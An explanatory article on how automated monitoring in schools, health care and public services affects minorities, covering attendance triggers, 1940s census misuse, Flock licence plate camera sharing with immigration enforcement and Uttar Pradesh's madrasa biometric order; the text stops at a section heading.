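# Surveillance of minority groups by automated systems in schools, health care and public services

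## What automated monitoring records, and why minorities are exposed to it

Automated monitoring is the routine recording of people by cameras, software and databases, together with the use of rules that act on those records. Schools, hospitals, benefit offices and police forces all practise it, and much of it grew out of ordinary paperwork, such as school attendance registers, medical records and income records. Computers made these records easier to search, combine and link to automatic responses. Members of ethnic, religious or sexual minorities, disabled pupils and immigrant families may encounter more of these systems than other people do, or may be harmed more by their errors.

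American schools use several kinds of automated monitoring. *AI surveillance in schools raises safety and equity concerns* (Ray and Boitey, 2026) describes hallway cameras with software that checks for weapons, and bathroom microphones that pick up gunshots or calls for help. Other programs scan what pupils type and search for. *As surveillance grows, student privacy protections lag* (Hurkadli and Stewart, 2026) cites a survey in which 88% of teachers said their school used activity monitoring, and another in which 42% said the monitoring continued off campus. It also reports that the average district had 2,982 separate digital tools in 2024–25. Many of these are for teaching, but each may have its own vendor, contract and database.

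### Why institutions monitor

Schools monitor pupils to stop shootings, bullying and suicides. ZeroEyes, which sells gun-detection software for cameras, was founded in 2018 after the shooting at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Florida. Minority pupils have a stake in this aim too. In a survey that Ray and Boitey cite, only 37% of Black and 40% of Hispanic secondary pupils agreed that they were safe from violence at school, against 53% of white pupils. Attendance systems are also meant to protect pupils, since an absent child may be ill or in danger, and a school that does not count absences will find out late. Benefit offices pay out public money based on what applicants tell them, and comparing those statements with other files is the obvious way to catch fraud. Police and immigration agencies cite the attacks of September 11, 2001 to justify sharing data. The Migration Policy Institute's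 *Seeking to Ramp Up Deportations* recounts the common view afterwards that some of the hijackers had entered the country because agencies did not share data.

The Emancipator's *Watched* (2026) reports little evidence so far that school surveillance products achieve what their vendors promise, from better test scores to saved lives. This doesn't show that the products don't work, but it is up to vendors to prove that they do. Word In Black's *Black Students Being Watched Under AI* (2025) cites 2023 research in which pupils at "high-surveillance" schools had lower maths scores, fewer college admissions and more suspensions, with Black pupils worst affected. This is weaker evidence against cameras than it seems, because schools already in trouble may well buy more of them.

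### Five links, and one pupil's absence

Every monitoring system has five linked parts. The first is capture, in which a person or device notes a fact about someone. The system stores that fact as a record. A rule, called the trigger, turns the record into an action such as an alert, a letter, a report or a disclosure. The recipient is the person or organization that gets the result. The consequence is what then happens to the person being monitored.

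Leila, a hypothetical thirteen-year-old pupil, misses three days of school in one term, one for a religious festival and two to interpret for her grandmother at a hospital. Each morning the teacher accurately marks her absent on a tablet. Her mother phones the office, but she speaks little English and the clerk's menu of excuses has no entry for either reason, so the absences are recorded as "unexcused". The district's software sends a warning letter for any pupil with three unexcused absences in a term and adds the pupil to the attendance officer's list. Leila's mother cannot read the letter, and the officer receives only a name and a number. A phone call may clear the matter up, or the family may face a fine or a court summons. If the district shares its list with the police, an officer may come to the door of a household in which one adult has no immigration papers.

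Nobody here has lied, and an auditor who checked only how the data were captured would find nothing wrong. But the menu of excuses, the threshold of three, the language of the letter and the sharing agreement all contributed to the harm, and changing any one of them would have reduced it.

### Where AI comes in, and where it does not

No step in Leila's chain needs artificial intelligence. AI enters such systems mainly in four forms. Image recognition runs as images are captured. A model trained on labelled pictures scores each camera frame for its likeness to a gun, a face or a number plate, and a score above a set value counts as a detection. Text classification applies the same idea to words. An Associated Press report in Newsday describes software that checks pupils' accounts and school-issued devices around the clock for signs of bullying, self-harm or suicide, and then alerts staff.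 A risk score condenses several records into one number meant to predict something. Data matching, which statisticians call record linkage, compares two databases to find the same person in both. It may use AI to weigh small differences in spelling or address, or just require that a name and a date of birth agree.

The other systems follow simple database rules, such as sending a letter when a count reaches three or handing over a file when an agency requests it. These rules can still do harm, because the harm depends on what the recipient does with the output, and the recipient of a wrong result seldom knows how sophisticated the system behind it was. The National Crime Information Center, the FBI database that police search during stops, began to include immigration files after 2001. According to the Migration Policy Institute, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could not confirm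 any violation for 42% of the immigration-related hits between 2002 and 2004. Some of those hits may have been correct but undocumented, but the officer who made the stop saw the same hit on the screen either way. Simple rules also tend to escape the scrutiny that buyers give to AI, since there is no vendor's accuracy figure to dispute and the rule looks like routine administration.

### Why few people can refuse

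Pupils have to attend school and, as Ray and Boitey point out, cannot avoid the cameras in its hallways. Poor families cannot easily refuse the school's laptop either. The ACLU of New Jersey cites a high school where 60% of pupils have low incomes, and many of them have no computer other than the monitored one from school. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, the main federal law on school records, also lets schools disclose those records without consent in several situations, including health or safety emergencies and lawful subpoenas.

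Patients and benefit claimants face a harsher version of the same choice. A hospital needs a history and an address, and a benefit programme needs to know income, household and often immigration status. Anyone who will not give this information must go without the treatment or the money, and the people most afraid of whoever receives their data are the most likely to stay away. The Migration Policy Institute describes anecdotal reports of immigrants worrying about visiting hospitals or sending children to school, and warns that people who are fully entitled to benefits may not apply. Pupils can instead say less. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, found that 58% of students do not share their true thoughts online because of monitoring, a figure cited in written evidence to the U.S. Congress (2025).

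### How the harm becomes unequal

Leila's case can illustrate four terms that are central to most disputes. Secondary use is using a record for a purpose other than the one it was collected for, as when police use her attendance file to look for likely offenders. A proxy is a recorded fact that stands in for membership of a group. Her school's records have no field for ethnicity, but they list her home language as Somali. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, as a school would if it sent Somali truants to court and phoned the parents of the others. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule burdens one group more without adequate justification, as a rule might if it excused absences only for festivals already printed on the school calendar. American law treats disparate treatment and disparate impact separately, and intent matters far more to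 disparate treatment.

Automated monitoring can harm groups unequally even where nobody intends it, most simply through where it is installed. If a district installs a system only where one group studies or lives, that group bears all of its mistakes, however accurate the system is. Ray and Boitey cite research from 2025 that found surveillance technology was more common in large, urban high schools with higher shares of minority and low-income pupils. Worries about violence may explain part of that pattern, but they don't reduce the harm to pupils whom the system wrongly flags.

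A system may also err more often for one group. Hurkadli and Stewart report that monitoring software frequently flags resources for gay and transgender pupils as inappropriate or sexually explicit, so a search for support can set off an alert. Other errors could affect anybody, such as those described by the Knight Institute, which litigates on free speech, in school software that flagged the text of Genesis and *Romeo and Juliet*. Distinguishing the two kinds of error requires comparing false positive rates between groups, meaning the share flagged among those who should not be.

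Even when error rates are equal, the same mistake can harm one person more than another. Suppose software wrongly flags ten pupils in each of two schools of equal size. In one school a counsellor reads the alerts, and ten pupils have an awkward conversation. In the other a police officer reads them. Hurkadli and Stewart mention several recorded instances in which immigration officers contacted students after monitoring software had flagged their activity. A statistical audit that compared only error rates would not distinguish students who face such contact from those who do not.

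The remaining route to exposure is secondary use, in which data collected for one purpose are used for another. It doesn't depend on errors, because accurate records are useful to the new recipient. A Florida school district gave pupils' grades and attendance data to the local police, who used them to build a list of potential future criminals. According to Ray and Boitey, the school board ended the agreement after a coalition of 30 organisations campaigned against it. On a far larger scale, the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body that the Trump administration set up in 2025, sought data for possible immigration enforcement from agencies that run tax, health, food and housing programmes.

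### Two older cases

The best-documented examples of secondary use against minorities come from the 1940s, when the machinery was punched cards and paper.

In 1942 the United States government removed people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast and held some 120,000 in camps. The War Department's *Final Report* (1943) calls the 1940 census "the most important single source of information prior to the evacuation". Soon after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the Census Bureau had copied the punched cards of all Japanese in the country and tabulated them for the army, and those tables became the basis of the removal plan. The army considered a new compulsory registration but rejected it, partly because it would take time and partly because people who expected removal might not answer accurately. The census answers were better evidence because people had no reason to be afraid when they gave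 them.

The law then in force forbade any use of census information to the detriment of the person who supplied it. In 1980 the bureau's director, Vincent Barabba, defended his predecessors by arguing that the law protected identifiable individuals and the bureau had released only totals. Okamura, in *The Myth of Census Confidentiality*, replied that the totals had been enough to carry out the plan. Okamura's argument is stronger, because the totals were very detailed. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) describes maps with the number of Japanese Americans on each city block, and for a small group a block count comes close to an address. Okamura also observes that Congress lifted census confidentiality only in late March 1942, after most of the planning. Scientific American's *Confirmed* reports that in August 1943 the bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses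 of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, seven days after the request. The New York Sun's *Census Bureau Aided Internment Of Japanese, Researchers Say* puts the list at 76 people. The disclosure was legal by then. There is no surviving record of the bureau releasing names for other parts of the country.

The Dutch case was deadlier and is harder to interpret. Before the war, the Netherlands had built a population register that its director said followed each person "from cradle to grave", and municipal registers commonly recorded religion. In January 1941 the German occupiers ordered everyone with a Jewish grandparent to register. In Amsterdam, officials compared the completed forms with the city's registry, then marked the cards of Jewish residents with a "J" and a clip (Tammes 2017, *Surviving the Holocaust*). One recovered list gives the addresses, dates of birth and occupations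 of 77,238 people. About 104,000 of the country's 140,000 Jews did not survive, or 74%, compared with 38% in Belgium and 25% in France (Griffioen and Zeller, *The Netherlands*).

It is uncertain how much of that gap the registers explain. Seltzer and Anderson point out that Jewish refugees living in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and think the best explanation is that the refugees avoided registration. Tammes offers two other explanations, that German Jews received more of the temporary exemptions from deportation and that immigrants may have understood the danger sooner. Griffioen and Zeller attribute the national differences mainly to the German police's sole control of deportations from the Netherlands, the police's use of deception, and the late growth of Dutch networks for hiding people, rather than to the registers. The registers probably made the persecution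 faster and more complete, but nobody can now measure by how much.

Shortly after the war, the Dutch authorities removed religion from both the census and the register. Seltzer and Anderson regard not collecting such data as the ultimate safeguard, but they also give the objections to it. Advocates for some minorities want detailed counts because programmes to redress discrimination depend on them. A school with no record of ethnicity, for example, cannot find out whether its attendance letters go mostly to one group. Also, no one can know in advance which facts will become dangerous. Persecutors have at times chosen their victims by education, residence in a city or ability to read.

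## Tracing where a record goes: school cameras and police searches

Accuracy tests will not uncover secondary use, so finding it takes a data map, a table with one row for each route a record can take. Its columns list the record, the store that holds it, the recipient, the setting that gives the recipient access, and any onward sharing, meaning whatever the recipient can pass to somebody else. The first three are often in the vendor's contract. The setting is harder to establish because it may differ from the written policy, and onward sharing is harder still because it happens inside another organisation.

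Licence plate readers at schools are a good practice case because journalists have obtained the logs and the manufacturer, Flock Safety, has described its settings in some detail. Flock is an Atlanta company that sells to police forces, businesses and schools. The 74, a nonprofit news organisation that covers education, found in procurement records that more than 100 public school systems had installed its devices. Wieland (2026) reports in *Flock Cameras Now Have Their Eye On Students* that some 150 colleges and universities have also installed them, and that some institutions are now leaving Flock.

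### From the camera to the cloud

A Flock camera photographs every vehicle that passes, and software reads the plate and attaches the time and place. The software also records colour, model and bumper stickers, according to The Waco Bridge's *Flock license plate cameras are surging in Texas* (2026). An officer without a plate number can search for a blue Toyota Corolla with stickers, or for cars that often travel together. The cameras do not scan faces, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Flock cameras help lead ICE to illegal immigrants* (2026). That gives parents little protection at a school gate, because a parent tends to arrive in the same car at the same time each weekday.

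The device uploads its encrypted data to Flock's storage on Amazon's cloud and then deletes its own copy. How long the cloud copy lasts depends on the customer. The default was 30 days until August 2026, when Garrett Langley, the company's chief executive, cut it to seven. Existing customers keep their current period, according to Langley (2026) in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*. A district that signed up under the old default therefore probably still holds a month of sightings, unless it has changed the setting. Police can also preserve particular sightings for longer as evidence.

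The ACLU of Indiana, a civil-liberties group, contrasts this with a reader that checks each plate against a list of wanted vehicles and discards the record if nothing matches. Such a reader could still catch a stolen car, but nobody could use it to find out where a neighbour's car was last Tuesday. Flock's network also keeps the sightings that match nothing, and it produces more than 20 billion scans a month. Retention is the first thing to look at on the map because outsiders can't search records that a school doesn't keep.

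### How a search reaches a school in another state

According to Flock Safety's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), a customer can share its sightings with one other agency, every agency within a chosen radius, its whole state, or nobody. It can also join the National Lookup, whose members can search one another's cameras for a complete plate number. The ACLU reports that Flock told Senator Ron Wyden 75% of its police customers had joined. The company has disabled the lookup in states such as California, where the law forbids sharing across state borders.

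A national search automatically checks every camera that customers share with the national database, including those of school districts, Blake Hitchcock, a police lieutenant in Carrollton, Georgia, told The 74. A school opens its cameras to these searches with a single setting. One search by a Texas sheriff's office covered 83,345 cameras in 6,809 networks, according to logs obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group.

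The Alvin Independent School District, south of Houston, has 30,000 pupils and eight Flock cameras, on which it has spent more than $50,000 since 2023. The 74 analysed one month of its audit log, from December 2025 to early January 2026, and published the results in February. That month, more than 3,100 police agencies ran over 733,000 searches that included Alvin's cameras. Thirty of those agencies, some as far away as Florida and Indiana, gave an immigration-related reason for 620 of the searches, or about one in 1,200.

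The immigration searches' share of the total is fair evidence that police don't use the network mainly to look for immigrants. It is much weaker evidence that those searches don't matter, because most of the 733,000 searches in Alvin's log came from distant agencies and appear there only because Alvin was included in the lookup. If the same agencies had searched twice as often for stolen cars, the share would have fallen by about half, but all 620 immigration searches would still have taken place.

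The figure of 620 counts searches, not people. One deputy in Grant County, Indiana, ran 238 of them, all as part of what the sheriff's office called a confidential investigation, with the logged reason "Immigration (civil/administrative) – Test". Flock logs a search for every agency whose cameras it covered, even if none of those cameras had recorded the car. Some searches may also be wrongly labelled as immigration searches, while some immigration searches may not be labelled as such. Police in Texas City blamed their labels on a clerical error, but S.T.O.P. (2026), a New York privacy group, found search patterns there that suggest unlabelled immigration searches. Alvin's board therefore cannot tell from the log how many parents, if any, immigration officers found with the help of its cameras.

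In The 74's records, out-of-state officers searched the school cameras far more often than the districts did. The districts' own officers investigated matters such as vandalism and speeding on campus. Alvin's settings appear to have stopped its officers from searching for immigration purposes, but outside officers could do so on the same eight cameras. A board member who read only the rule for the district's own staff would have misunderstood what the system allowed.

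Alvin is unlikely to be an exception. 404 Media's *Florida's Wildlife Cops Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* reports that immigration-related searches by nine agencies besides the wildlife officers, including Grant County's sheriff, reached the cameras at Ball State University in January. 404 Media's earlier *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* reports that logs from Danville, Illinois, contained more than 4,000 lookups police made for federal agencies or with a possible immigration focus.

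### What the recipient can do next

Some of these recipients have immigration powers. Section 287(g) of the Immigration and Nationality Act lets the federal government deputise local officers for certain immigration duties, and The 74 reports that the programme has grown by 600% in President Trump's second term. Three of the ten agencies with the most immigration searches in Alvin's log take part. One is in Galveston County, where Constable Justin West says deputies use the cameras "to determine locations and travel patterns". Another is the Florida Fish and Wildlife Conservation Commission, which has nearly 800 officers in the programme. Readers are unlikely to guess from a list of sharing partners that a wildlife agency enforces immigration law, so the map should note each recipient's powers beside its name.

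Other officers have no such powers but run searches when federal agents ask. Hitchcock told The 74 that his department would help with an immigration case "no questions asked". A Florida trooper was more guarded, telling the Washington Examiner that if ICE can show a warrant for someone's arrest or deportation, the trooper looks up where that person's car has been and tells the agents which area it frequents and when. The camera owner's log would contain the search and the stated reason, but not what the trooper then told ICE. The school's deletion date also has no effect on what an agent has already written down.

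Federal agencies have sometimes had direct access to school plate readers. The Huffman Independent School District, north-east of Houston, gave US Border Patrol access to its readers in May 2025. Flock has since restricted federal access. In August 2025 it announced that it had paused its federal pilot projects, and in *Ensuring Local Compliance* (2025) it promised to label federal users as such and exclude them from statewide and national lookups. Some federal agencies remain customers, including national parks, veterans' hospitals and military bases. According to Flock Safety's *Does Flock Share Data With ICE or Federal Agencies?*, they can still arrange one-to-one sharing with a local agency that allows it.

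Flock Safety's general defence, in *Does Flock Share Data With ICE?* (2026), is that customers, including school districts, own their data and decide who may see it, and that ICE has no direct access. Alvin's log is consistent with all of this. The district was in the lookup, the lookup admitted police from Florida and Georgia, and some of those police were working for or with immigration agents. Flock's assurance covers who receives the data directly, but an immigrant parent has more reason to worry about who gets it from them. Customers also need to know their settings to control access. Police in Mountain View, California, did not know that nationwide access was switched on until they discovered it, according to a City of Berkeley (2026) paper.

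Changing vendors may not help. *ICE Is Spiking Its Use of Flock Cameras to Apprehend Immigrants* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a Flock spokesperson who described the company as the only major plate-reader company without a Department of Homeland Security contract. *I'm Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock* (Stanley, 2025) notes that in 2019 ICE was using a system run by Flock's competitor Motorola. A school that replaces its cameras has to trace again where its records go, and ICE may be a direct recipient.

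Schools can also receive records. The Nevada Independent reports that the Clark County School District in Las Vegas has had access to the nationwide network since at least August 2024 through an agreement with a police foundation, and was still discussing buying its own cameras in 2025. Its police chief has paused use of the system pending a review. A district with this access needs rows for what its staff can look up about other people's movements.

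### Why police want the wide search

Both people who commit crimes and people in danger travel across city and state lines. Hitchcock cites a one-year-old kidnapped at gunpoint in 2020, some 60 miles from Carrollton, whom his officers rescued with the help of Flock cameras. West told The 74 that the Galveston searches led to several arrests. In Hewitt, Texas, police put a man's car on a hotlist because a resident had a protective order against him, and officers stepped in when he approached her home. According to Langley, the network detected more than 1,000 missing people and 20,000 stolen cars in July 2026.

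These cases are good evidence that the cameras can help, but weaker evidence of how much crime they prevent. Police in Robinson, Texas, credited their 11 cameras with a steep fall in burglary and vehicle theft, but The Waco Bridge notes that crime was also falling nationally. Nobody knows how many of the 1,000 missing people would have been found without the cameras.

It is harder for a school board to decide whether its own cameras need to be in the lookup. The 74 put the network at some 90,000 cameras, so Alvin's eight are about one in 11,000, and the child in Georgia would very probably have been found without them. But every small owner could reason that way, and if they all left there would be no network. A school that left would also lose the lookup for its own officers, because access depends on sharing.

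Until recently, officers could do little to narrow a shared search. A police lieutenant in Mesquite, Texas, told The 74 that there was no efficient way to leave out school districts. Since August 2026, Flock has offered camera owners a filter that lets them, for example, allow outside agencies to search for a missing person or a stolen vehicle but block immigration searches. This seems the most sensible compromise on offer, though it depends on officers entering accurate reasons for their searches. *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) quotes Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice, a public interest law firm, who says such changes miss the basic problem, which is that police rather than judges decide when to search.

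### Hotlists: alerts as the car passes

A search covers stored sightings. A hotlist is a list of plates that the system compares with each passing car, alerting police at once if there is a match. Many agencies use hotlists from the FBI's National Crime Information Center (NCIC). These are divided by topic, such as stolen vehicles and missing persons, and EFF found that one topic is "Immigration Violator".

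Only ICE can add entries to that list, which covers people deported for serious crimes and foreign-born people who have broken some section of immigration law. It includes administrative warrants, which ICE agents issue without a judge. ICE may attach a licence plate to an entry when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the person may be driving that car. Because a plate identifies a vehicle, the alert would be the same if a sister or neighbour had borrowed the car for the school run.

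Each agency turns immigration alerts on or off in Flock's administrator settings. An alert goes to the local agency, and ICE receives it only if someone there passes it on. Officers with 287(g) powers may stop the car themselves. EFF sent dozens of public records requests asking which alert topics agencies had selected. Thirteen agencies had supplied records when EFF published its findings, and some had immigration alerts on while others had them off. The police in Sparks, Nevada, had them on even though their public web page lists immigration enforcement as a prohibited use.

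Thirteen replies are too few to estimate how common the setting is, and there seems to be no count for school police departments. The Alvin figures don't help, because The 74 counted searches and a hotlist match needs no search. A district could have no immigration searches in its log and still send its own officers alerts about parents' cars.

Users can also make and share custom hotlists. According to Footnote4a, a watchdog group that The Waco Bridge cites, a car can be listed without any connection to a suspected crime. Police in Denver repeatedly pulled over a man whose car someone had added to a hotlist by mistake. Langley reports fewer than nine human-reported errors per million alerts, but that figure may well leave out cases in which the camera read the plate correctly and the list was wrong. The immigration files in the FBI's database have been unreliable before, as the unconfirmed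 hits of 2002 to 2004 showed.

### Drawing the map

For a district with Alvin's cameras and sharing, and with the immigration hotlist switched on, the map would look roughly like this.

| Record | Store | Recipient | Setting | Onward sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sighting of a car | Flock's cloud, 7 or 30 days by default | The district's own police | User accounts | Anyone the officer tells |
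| Sighting of a car | The same | Every agency in the National Lookup | National Lookup on | ICE on request; 287(g) officers may act themselves |
| Sighting of a car | The same | State police | One-to-one sharing | Depends on the state; in Texas the state police have a 287(g) agreement |
| Hotlist alert | Flock's system and the officer's device | The agency that selected the topic | NCIC topic menu | ICE, if an officer calls |
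| Audit log entry for a search | Flock, permanently | Every agency whose cameras the search covered | Automatic | Journalists and residents, through public records requests |

The last row is included because the log is also a record with its own recipients. The log may now be less informative. According to Have I Been Flocked's *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup*, Flock told customers in January 2026 that it would remove officers' names, the plates searched and free-text reasons from the version that camera owners see.

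A map also goes out of date quickly. The Texas state police had data-sharing agreements with 122 local agencies in February 2026 and with 206 by late July. Meanwhile, *At least 900 Flock cameras have been unplugged in Texas* (Runnels, 2026) reports that 14 Texas cities and counties had dropped their Flock contracts by late September.

A board member can put the questions below to the district's own staff. Outsiders can file a public records request, and EFF publishes sample wording that asks for a printout or screenshot of the menu of hotlist topics. Some agencies will refuse, as the police in Akron, Ohio, did. Where possible, the answers should be dated and come from the live settings.

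1. What does each device record, and does it point at the school's own car park or at a public road?
2. Where does the vendor keep the record, after how many days does it delete it, and who can save a copy for longer?
3. Which outside agencies can search the record today?
4. Which setting admits each of them: one-to-one, radius, statewide or national?
5. For which types of offence can they search, and is immigration among them?
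6. Which of them have a 287(g) agreement, and which run searches when federal agents ask?
7. Which hotlists do the cameras check, which NCIC topics are on, and who can add a plate to a custom list?
8. Who receives an alert, and whom may that person call?
9. What can a recipient keep after the school has deleted its own copy?
10. In the last month, how many searches came from outside, and how many of those concerned the school?
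11. Which outside systems can the school's own staff search?
12. Who will check these answers again, and when?

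## Examining the trigger: attendance systems and what an absence sets off

A data map shows who can access a record, but whether anything happens to the person depends on the trigger. Attendance is a good way to learn how to examine triggers, because every school counts absences and most attach some consequence to them.

### Register, fingerprint and face

A teacher who takes the register on paper or a tablet knows the pupils and can correct a mark when a bus arrives late. The weak point is what the system records when nobody enters a mark. Camp, Acosta and colleagues (2026), in *Immigration Enforcement Actions and Empty Desks*, dropped one year of data from an American district partly because staff did not yet have to mark pupils present, so a forgotten absence would look like attendance. Biometric systems usually reverse this default, so a pupil the machine does not recognise counts as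 absent until somebody corrects the entry.

Fingerprint and face systems both begin with enrolment, when the software stores a template for each person. A fingerprint template records the positions of the points where ridges end or split. A face template is a list of numbers produced by a neural network, which has been trained on many photographs to give similar lists for two pictures of the same person. Each morning the device makes a new template, and the software scores its similarity to the stored one. A score above a set value counts as a match.

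Some systems verify a person's identity by comparing a finger scan with the template of one named person. With Aadhaar, India's national identity number, the device sends the number and the scan to a central database, which returns a yes or no. Other systems identify people by comparing a face with every template on a list, which is necessary when a teacher photographs a whole class.

Identification gets harder as the list of faces grows. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in 10,000 comparisons. A stranger's face then has a 0.4% chance of matching somebody in a class of 40, and about a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.9999^1000) in a school of 1,000.

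### How a match fails

A false match marks an absent pupil present, so nobody looks for a child who may be in trouble, while a missed match marks a present pupil absent. Raising the score required for a match reduces false matches but increases missed ones, and no setting eliminates both.

Matches fail because a finger is wet or worn, the room is dark, or the connection drops, and children's biometrics also change as they grow. India requires children to update their Aadhaar biometrics at five and again at fifteen, and the Government of Goa's *UIDAI Calls on Schools for Timely Aadhaar Mandatory Biometric Updates* (2025) put the number of overdue updates at about 170 million. PIB's *Over 100,000 Schools have been saturated by UIDAI's special drive* (2026) reports that an update drive has since covered more than 103,000 schools. Even so, the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) reports that 25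 million children are still waiting in Uttar Pradesh alone. Scans are most likely to fail for children with overdue updates, though an overdue update doesn't mean that a scan will fail.

Small error rates add up when a warning depends on the number of recorded absences. If a pupil attends all 60 days of a term, the school's scanner misses 2% of genuine matches and nobody corrects the entries, the system will record 1.2 absences on average. The chance that it records three or more is about 12%, and three were enough for a warning letter in the district of Leila, the hypothetical pupil from the first section. This calculation assumes that misses are random, but they probably recur in the same children, such as those with an old template or a disability that affects their hands. Fewer families would then get a letter, but some would get one every term.

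Letting a teacher override the machine is the obvious remedy and a good one, but it again allows the faked entries that many biometric systems are meant to prevent.

### Writing out the trigger

A reviewer should be able to state any attendance trigger in one sentence that gives the number of absences, the kind of absence, the period they are counted over and what the system does in response. Each of these is a choice, as the rule in Leila's district shows.

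| Part of the trigger | In Leila's district | A change that would have spared her the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A whole day, marked each morning | Counting half-days, if each of her two hospital visits took only a morning |
| Threshold | Three absences | Four |
| Period | One term | A rolling month, if the absences fell far apart |
| Excuses | Whatever is on the clerk's menu | An entry for any religious festival, or for a relative's medical care |
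| Action | Letter and listing, both automatic | A phone call with an interpreter before either |

Laws set some of these parts. California's education code classes a pupil as truant after three full days in a school year without a valid excuse, so Leila's absences, as her school recorded them, would make her truant. In England a school must consider a fine once a pupil has missed ten half-day sessions without authorisation within ten school weeks. Leila would have four unauthorised sessions, because the Education Act 1996 exempts days that the parents' religious body sets apart for observance.

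Truancy rules normally count only unexcused absences, while chronic absence, the other common American measure, counts all absences. *The Effect of the Second Trump Administration* (Slungaard Mumma, 2025) gives the usual definition of chronic absence, missing 10% or more of school days, and reports an average rate of about 27% in the Connecticut schools it covers. A threshold that more than a quarter of pupils cross may be a sensible basis for offering help, but it is a poor basis for punishment.

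### Religious holidays, illness and disability

Schools mostly close for the holidays of the majority, so pupils of other faiths can expect absences from the start of the year. An Orthodox Jewish pupil in the United States can miss seven weekdays in September and October for festivals alone. If the school has held 40 days of classes by then, that pupil has missed 17.5% of them and counts as chronically absent, even with a signed note for every day. The two Eid festivals move about eleven days earlier each year, and some families wait for a sighting of the moon to fix the date. A rule that requires a week's notice of the exact date will make some of those absences unexcused.

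Disability produces a different pattern, with frequent short absences for appointments, flare-ups or exhaustion. Schools often ask for a doctor's note each time, so families who can't easily see a doctor collect unexcused absences for illnesses that other families can document. Schools also cause some absences themselves by suspending students. The American district that Camp and colleagues studied records suspensions separately from illness. Any trigger should exclude suspended days, because otherwise the school will count one punishment as evidence for the next.

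Pupils still miss lessons when their absences are excused, and a sick child who misses 30 days needs a plan for catching up with or without a note. The best arrangement is probably two triggers. One would count every absence and lead only to offers of help. The other would count unexplained absences and could lead to a sanction, but only after somebody has spoken to the family.

### The madrasa order in Uttar Pradesh

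In June 2026 Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, made Aadhaar-linked biometric attendance compulsory in madrasas (Islamic schools). Reports differ on which madrasas the order covers. New Kerala's *Aadhaar Biometric Attendance Made Mandatory in UP Madrasas, Welcomed by Clerics* (2026) limits it to government-aided madrasas, while the Hindi news site Khas Khabar (2026) reports that it covers all recognised ones. The difference is large, since an earlier report, Mangalorean's *Biometric attendance for madrasa teachers in UP*, counted 560 aided madrasas and 16,000 registered ones. Both accounts of the June order include pupils as well as teachers and other staff.

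Fingerprint attendance records already affected teachers' pay. Officials said in 2026 that biometric attendance was compulsory in all aided madrasas and that district officers compiled the records before releasing salaries. In November 2025 the Aligarh district had extended the rule to all its madrasa teachers. A minority-affairs official there cited security concerns in educational institutions, according to NDTV's *Biometric Attendance Made Compulsory For Madrasa Teachers In Uttar Pradesh's Aligarh*. The district's head also said that an effort to identify "illegal madrasas" was on hold.

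The reason given for the June order was fraud. A video from a madrasa in Barabanki seemed to show staff marking teachers present with plastic name cards instead of thumbprints. Investigators in Jaunpur were examining a claim that a manager's relatives had supplied the thumbprints. The Barabanki madrasa's managers called the video misleading and said it showed a test, with several cards scanned at once, after an engineer had repaired the machine, according to press reports collected by India's National Human Rights Commission (NHRC, 2026).

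If the allegations are true, the Aadhaar link is a reasonable response. The Barabanki device reportedly did not check fingerprints against any records outside the school, and an online check against the national database would expose a relative's thumbprint. Two clerics welcomed the order. Maulana Khalid Rasheed Farangi Mahli, who chairs the Islamic Centre of India, said it would help ensure that teachers attend and that classes start and end on time. Maulana Qari Abrar Jamal of Jamiat Himayatul Islam saw it as a way for madrasas to take part in nation-building.

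But the alleged fraud and Farangi Mahli's main argument were both about teachers' pay, which doesn't explain why pupils need to give a fingerprint. New Kerala does not report what, if anything, happens when a pupil's scan fails. The order would also create a verified list of who studies in each madrasa, in a state that has been looking for unregistered madrasas. Nobody has reported the data being used in that search, but a parent could fairly ask who will receive the list.

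### Whether other schools face the same rule

Other schools in the state face attendance rules, but this one apparently does not. Hindustan Times' *Ensure sec school teachers, staff mark biometric attendance* (2024) describes an order that tied the pay of staff in government secondary schools to attendance recorded on biometric machines. Thousands of them had ignored it. Primary teachers resisted more openly. When the state introduced a digital register for them in July 2024, only 2% of 609,000 teachers used it on the first day. After a week of protests, the government suspended it for two months, according to IANS's *Yogi govt suspends digital attendance for teachers for two months*. Upadhyay (2025) reports in *Teachers' Absence In Schools Frustrates RTE Act* that the Allahabad High Court gave the state three months in December 2025 to frame a policy on teachers' attendance.

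The state's secondary schools must also record pupils' attendance online each day. *UP Board asks 33 districts to ensure 100% online attendance in schools* (Kumari, 2026) describes a web portal and a mobile app, but does not mention fingerprints or Aadhaar. In 33 districts no more than 10% of schools were complying, and in Bhadohi none of the 196 schools was. The board wrote to district inspectors in response. Jagran's *UP Board* (2026) reports that schools which record attendance online will also get priority as examination centres.

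The closest parallel for pupils is an older face-recognition scheme in state boarding schools for girls from poor families. Free Press Journal's *Facial recognition to mark attendance in UP schools* reports that the scheme is meant to catch proxy teachers and "ghost" pupils who exist only on paper. The madrasa order therefore addresses a problem that other schools also have.

The state can reply that madrasas have their own board, which is accountable for public money and acted on a specific scandal. That would explain the timing of the order, but it is less convincing as a reason for stricter rules, given how widely staff elsewhere ignored weaker ones. Organised teachers in ordinary schools also won a pause, and a religious minority under suspicion may find it harder to refuse. A reviewer assessing whether the order amounts to disparate treatment should ask the state for its evidence of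 faked attendance by type of school, and for the rule it applied to each.

India has no nationwide requirement for biometric attendance of pupils. In August 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a petition for one and told the petitioner to try a high court, according to Careers360's *SC refuses to entertain PIL for mandatory biometric attendance system in schools* (2026).

### Karnataka's rule for every government school

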